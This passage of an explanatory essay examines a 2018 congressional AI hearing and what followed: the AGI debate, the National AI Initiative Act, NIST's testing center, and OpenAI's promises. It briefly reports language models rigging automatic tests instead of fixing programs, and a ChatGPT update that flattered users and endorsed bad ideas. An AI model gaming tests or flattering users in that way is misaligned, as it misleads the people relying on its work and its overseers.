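The argument also assumes that people will remain better at many of the tasks. With AGI as OpenAI defined it, many jobs would have few tasks that people did better. Patients might still prefer human nurses, but nurses would then keep their jobs because of that preference rather than their skill. Nobody raised this with Li, and Brockman did not press the point. He told Lipinski that AI would both create and destroy jobs. In his written statement, he expected "creative computers partnering with creative humans" to drive growth after AGI, but also asked what people would do with their time as work became a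 smaller part of life.

Persons said nobody really knew how AI would affect jobs. A few minutes later Weber asked whether the new jobs would be worth the transformation, and all three witnesses said yes. In written testimony, Carbonell listed mass unemployment among "common AI myths," arguing that earlier technologies had eventually created jobs.

Early data gives some support to Li's distinction between enhancing and replacing people, but also some reason to worry about jobs. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to estimate in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, while employment held up where they used it to assist workers. Other causes,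 such as a slump in technology hiring, are hard to rule out completely.

### What the two disagreed about

Li and Brockman did not argue with each other about AGI at the hearing. When Esty asked about diversity, Li said that waking up in 20 years to a field that still lacked it "would be my doomsday scenario." Brockman said he agreed completely and described an OpenAI program that trained people from underrepresented backgrounds.

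Brockman and Li's difference appears only in writing. After the hearing, Comstock asked the witnesses which research path would best advance AGI. According to the House Science Committee record, Li answered, "I caution against the notion of AGI as the focus of this endeavor." Her reasons were that researchers did not agree that the distinction between AI and AGI was necessary or even made sense, and that AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and healthcare. Because the question was about research goals, she was not denying that AGI could be dangerous.

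Brockman had given the opposing argument in his written statement. He wrote that problems such as bias and privacy were the easiest to understand, because they applied to existing systems, and that companies had the most incentive to fix them, while AGI's problems were neglected and might arrive sooner than people believed. He still wrote that the existing problems required "serious attention." The disagreement was therefore about where extra effort would do the most good. His answer depends on companies fixing present faults largely by themselves, and on useful safety work being possible before AGI exists. Li thought people had to learn from AI's current mistakes and "contain them before they grow," which would make work on present faults preparation for later ones.

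His claim about incentives has turned out to be half right. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women after outsiders measured those errors and named the companies. But when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the face test in August 2018, Amazon, which the first study had not covered, got 31% of these women wrong. The incentive is weaker when the people harmed are not the ones buying the software. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of bad matches. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

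The boat's fault has since appeared in commercial products. Developers now train language models to write software partly by rewarding them when automatic tests pass, and models have sometimes learned to rig the tests instead of fixing the program. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. This used approval as a proxy for helpfulness, as the boat's reward had used points as a proxy for winning the race.

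Such failures support both witnesses' arguments, because they arise from misspecified goals, as Brockman warned, and endanger ordinary users of a product already on sale, as Li had stressed. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. These failures make misspecified goals a present problem as well as a future one, and weaken the case for treating them as separate from the faults that companies have reason to fix. They do not amount to the sudden transformation of society that Brockman called the core danger.

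### What Li and Brockman have said since

Li still has little use for the term "AGI." "I frankly don't even know what AGI means," she said at a conference in October 2024. That year she co-founded World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional space, continuing her interest in what the statue caption had missed. But she no longer considers only the effects that people can already see. She co-led the expert group whose June 2025 report to California's governor advised lawmakers to consider risks from advanced AI that had not yet materialized.

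Brockman did not mention extinction in 2018, but he has since used stronger language. In May 2023, he, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever wrote on OpenAI's website that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that "given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive." A year later Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Leike was describing commercial pressure at OpenAI, whereas Brockman had feared in 2018 that a military race would push developers to skip safety checks. Brockman and Altman replied to Leike that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and promised rigorous testing.

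## What the witnesses asked of Congress and what was done

The witnesses mostly wanted the government to learn more about AI, fund more research and open the field to more people. None of them asked Congress to restrict AI research or require developers to get a license.

### The requests

Brockman's main recommendation in his spoken testimony was to "start measuring progress in this field," so that officials could plan from forecasts instead of intuition. In his written statement, he said governments should find out where the field stood, how quickly progress was accelerating and what roadblocks lay ahead. OpenAI's compute study was his model for this work.

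He also wanted governments to lay the groundwork for international coordination, and he thought measurement was the practical place to start. Each government that measured AI would have a team with good reason to discuss common measures with its foreign counterparts, and those talks could lead to global standards. He warned that a more adversarial climate would make a good outcome less likely. His call for coordination is in some tension with his answering "yes" when Weber asked whether losing dominance in AI would hurt the country, since a government determined to stay ahead has reason to keep its measurements private.

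Brockman voiced his opposition to a new agency only in the question session, when Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether Congress should create one. According to the House Science Committee transcript, Brockman said existing agencies were well set up for the job and that he was encouraged to hear talk of giving it to NIST. He also mentioned GAO and DIUx, a Pentagon unit that works with technology companies and had run a public competition using satellite images. He suggested that the government hold more competitions and build standard environments for testing robots.

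Brockman told Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, that universities were finding it hard to compete with industry, which paid far more, and that academics had no clear way to get computing power on the scale of OpenAI's Dota cluster. He said only that there needed to be "some story" for how they would. In his written answers, he proposed research grants with no strings attached, direct funding for doctoral students, and public datasets that represent the whole population. He acknowledged that OpenAI would also benefit from the datasets.

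Li wanted public money for research because AI was "too important to be owned by private interests alone." In her written statement, she also called for much greater knowledge of AI in all three branches of government, and for education and diversity programs that start as early as possible. She went further than Brockman on regulation, writing that licensing and certification "will have to expand" to cover technology that does medical, legal and other regulated work without a person involved. She phrased this as a prediction, but in a written answer she also said governments could use "even legislation" to keep research transparent and directed at the common good.

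Persons relayed requests from participants in the GAO's forum. Some wanted a "safe space" where companies could share sensitive data, and one cited researchers who credited such sharing with reducing aviation accidents. Persons also asked for research into systems that can explain their decisions, and for regulatory sandboxes, where regulators try out rules on a small scale before applying them widely. He wanted better labor statistics too, and wrote in his statement to the House Science Committee that no comprehensive federal data source covered AI's effects on employment.

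Foster wanted Congress to restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions until it lost its funding in the 1990s. He asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technical capacity to deal with issues like AI. Persons began to answer, but Weber, who was in the chair, interrupted and said, "I can answer that." Foster had also found GAO's year-old forum a little dated. GAO has since enlarged its technology staff, which gives Congress more advice but not the separate office Foster wanted.

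### The National AI Initiative Act

Congress took up many of these ideas in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. The table compares the requests with the act's text in *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| Request in 2018 | What the Act provides | How it falls short of the request |
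|---|---|---|
| Measurement of AI progress (Brockman) | An advisory committee to report on the science, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence" | The committee gives advice and does not run tests |
| International coordination (Brockman) | Support for cooperation with "strategic allies" | Leaves out rivals such as China |
| Computing power for universities (Brockman) | A task force to study a shared national resource | A plan, with no computers |
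| Public research and wider education (Li) | Research grants, school programs and fellowships to recruit AI faculty | Depends on later funding decisions |
| Data sharing (Persons) | NIST guidance within a year | Sharing is voluntary |
| Explainable systems (Persons) | A NIST framework for managing AI risks, with common definitions of terms such as explainability | Use is voluntary |
| Better labor statistics (Persons) | A National Academies study of AI and the workforce, including gaps in the data | One study, not a regular survey |

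The defense bill omitted some of the witnesses' requests. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), which covers every AI provision in the bill, lists no regulatory sandboxes and no program to teach judges or members of Congress about AI.

The Act authorized about $391 million for NIST's AI work and $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, over fiscal years 2021 to 2025. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in separate bills. The initiative expires after ten years, at the start of 2031.

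There is little evidence that the hearing led to the Act. The Act began as a bill by Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, according to AI Law Wiki's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. Both were on the Science Committee in 2018. Johnson, its senior Democrat, had submitted a statement to the hearing calling for steady funding of AI research, education and coordination, which is broadly what the Act later set out to do, but she wrote it without having heard the witnesses. A 2016 White House research plan, which Lipinski summarized at the hearing, had already listed long-term research, public datasets, standards and workforce needs as priorities. Neither AGORA nor Stanford HAI links the Act to the hearing, and there is no sign that the hearing prompted the later programs at NIST and the NSF.

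On the day of the hearing, Comstock and Smith announced a bill directing NIST to continue supporting the development of AI and data science. A later section of federal law uses almost the same words, directing NIST's director to "continue to support the development of artificial intelligence and data science." This is the closest match in wording between the hearing and later law, but the witnesses cannot have inspired it, because the committee had drafted its bill before they spoke.

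### Measurement at NIST

NIST published its risk management framework in January 2023. It helps organizations identify, assess and reduce the risks of an AI system, but nobody has to use it. In March 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, drafted the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require federal agencies to use the framework.

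The framework is about managing risk and does not track how fast AI is improving. NIST's testing center comes closer to what Brockman wanted. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name follows a wider change in federal vocabulary. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The new term covers both narrow and general AI and suggests something beyond either.

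The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April 2026 lasted days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

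The Associated Press also found that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. Two former officials said a White House office had begun informally supervising the center. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

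Officials can still use test results that they don't publish, but those results can't help forecasts replace intuition in public debate, as Brockman hoped they would. Withholding results also makes it harder for foreign governments to compare measures, which was how he expected coordination to begin. Britain and the United States have both completed the first step of his plan by creating the kind of team he described.

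The government is still working on measurement. In July 2026 NIST started a program that grades AI models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026), *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Exclusive data are useful because a model cannot have learned the answers in training. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026), *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. The program is close to Brockman's idea of government setting "some of the goalposts," though good results in three fields would not show how near AI is to doing most valuable work. On November 24 NIST also invited comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much AI adds to what people can do without it. The guide covers testing methods, so it does not supply the missing results.

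Much of the measurement Brockman asked for has happened outside government. Epoch AI tracks training compute, and Stanford publishes a survey of the field called the AI Index, which OpenAI was helping to develop in 2018.

### Computing power for universities

Brockman's complaint about university computing has slowly led to more concrete action. The task force that Congress ordered in the 2020 Act was to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers across the country. The NSF began a pilot in January 2024. In September 2026 it announced a center to run the resource and widen access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will operate the center jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF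 Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

A month earlier, the NSF had announced regional computing hubs, to be built through partnerships that include state and local governments. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the $100 million program will support ten hubs at first. That averages at most $10 million a hub. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 was nearly a hundred times the program's budget.

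Universities will not train the largest models with that money. They may not need to, since important ideas can be cheap to test, as the transformer was. But researchers who want to study how the largest models behave, including how they fail, will still depend on the companies that own them.

The shared resource is also the clearest case of a 2018 witness influencing the law, though not through the hearing. In 2019 Li co-founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), named after the approach she had described to Congress. Stanford HAI says it had "a leading role shaping the legislation" for the resource. This is the institute's own account, and universities like Stanford stand to benefit from the resource. Still, no comparably direct claim connects Brockman's testimony to a law.

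### OpenAI's promises

Brockman had a copy of the OpenAI Charter at the witness table, and his written statement drew three commitments from it. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would assist it instead of competing with it. If AGI produced as much value as 100 Microsofts or more, the returns "beyond some point" should not belong only to a small group. And developers should treat one another as friendly competitors who could come together "under one roof in some form" before anyone built AGI.

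These promises are hard to enforce. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to deserve help, so an outsider could hardly prove that it had broken its word. It also gave no figure for the point beyond which others should share in the returns. The hope of cooperation is easier to check, and it had not come true by late 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were still building their largest models separately.

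Brockman also pointed to OpenAI's legal structure as assurance. When Comstock asked who should do AGI research, he replied in writing that any institution developing advanced AI should be "structurally aligned with the interests of humanity," and that "OpenAI is structured to serve this function," according to the House Science Committee record. At the time OpenAI was a nonprofit, with no shareholders to pay. It has since moved its business into a for-profit company. Brockman did say that institutions with other structures could serve the same purpose, so the change does not break a promise. But it removes the feature that made his assurance easiest to believe in 2018, because OpenAI now has to weigh the return its investors expect against sharing benefits widely.

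### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of AI companies often accuse them of using talk about AGI to shape regulation in their own favor. Economists call this regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. Warnings about AGI could help a company by making its technology sound powerful and drawing attention away from faults in products already on sale. If lawmakers respond by requiring expensive licenses, a large company can pay for the lawyers and safety tests, while a small competitor may have to give up.

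The usual reply is that a warning can be true even when it benefits whoever gives it. A drug company gains when regulators keep out untested competitors, but untested drugs are still dangerous. Lawmakers can also protect small developers by applying strict rules only to the largest systems. And companies benefit from avoiding regulation, so those that play down the risks deserve the same suspicion.

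Brockman's testimony is poor evidence for the version of the charge that involves licenses. He did not ask for licenses, opposed a new agency, and proposed nothing that would have burdened a competitor. OpenAI had little business to protect at the time. He told Esty that questions about the ethics of AI and who benefits from it should not be "in the hands solely of people like me."

Brockman's requests would have placed little or no burden on OpenAI, and some would have helped it. He described the approach he wanted as "low touch" and offered OpenAI's help to governments that set up their own measurement programs. When Debbie Lesko, an Arizona Republican, asked about espionage, he said that deciding which research was too powerful to share was "kind of up to each company." He presented this as a weakness that developers were only starting to address, but he did not ask Congress to act on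 it. Eight years later, the Associated Press described the industry as still largely trusted to police itself. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

Brockman's modest requests may have reflected sincere uncertainty. He told Congress that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, and someone who believes that has good reason to ask for measurement before regulation. But the same policy also served OpenAI's interests in 2018, so we cannot tell from the testimony whether uncertainty or self-interest explains the requests.

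OpenAI's position changed as its business grew. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an agency to license AI, though Brockman had told McNerney that no such new body was needed. By then OpenAI had a leading product, and critics would expect a company in that position to favor licenses. Its models had also become much more capable, which would give anyone sincerely worried about AI more reason to want licensing. More recently OpenAI has asked policymakers to give NIST's testing center more money and support, which is close to what Brockman requested in 2018. Brockman has also made political donations related to AI regulation.

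Li's record is too mixed for a simple contrast between her as a public-spirited academic and Brockman as a company man. She opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models, and then helped lead the state's expert group on the subject. Her opposition does not necessarily contradict her testimony, because the licensing she foresaw in 2018 was for particular uses of AI, such as medical and legal work, not for building large models. Her company, World Labs, now gives her a commercial stake in how governments regulate AI developers, but she also had one in 2018 through her job at Google.
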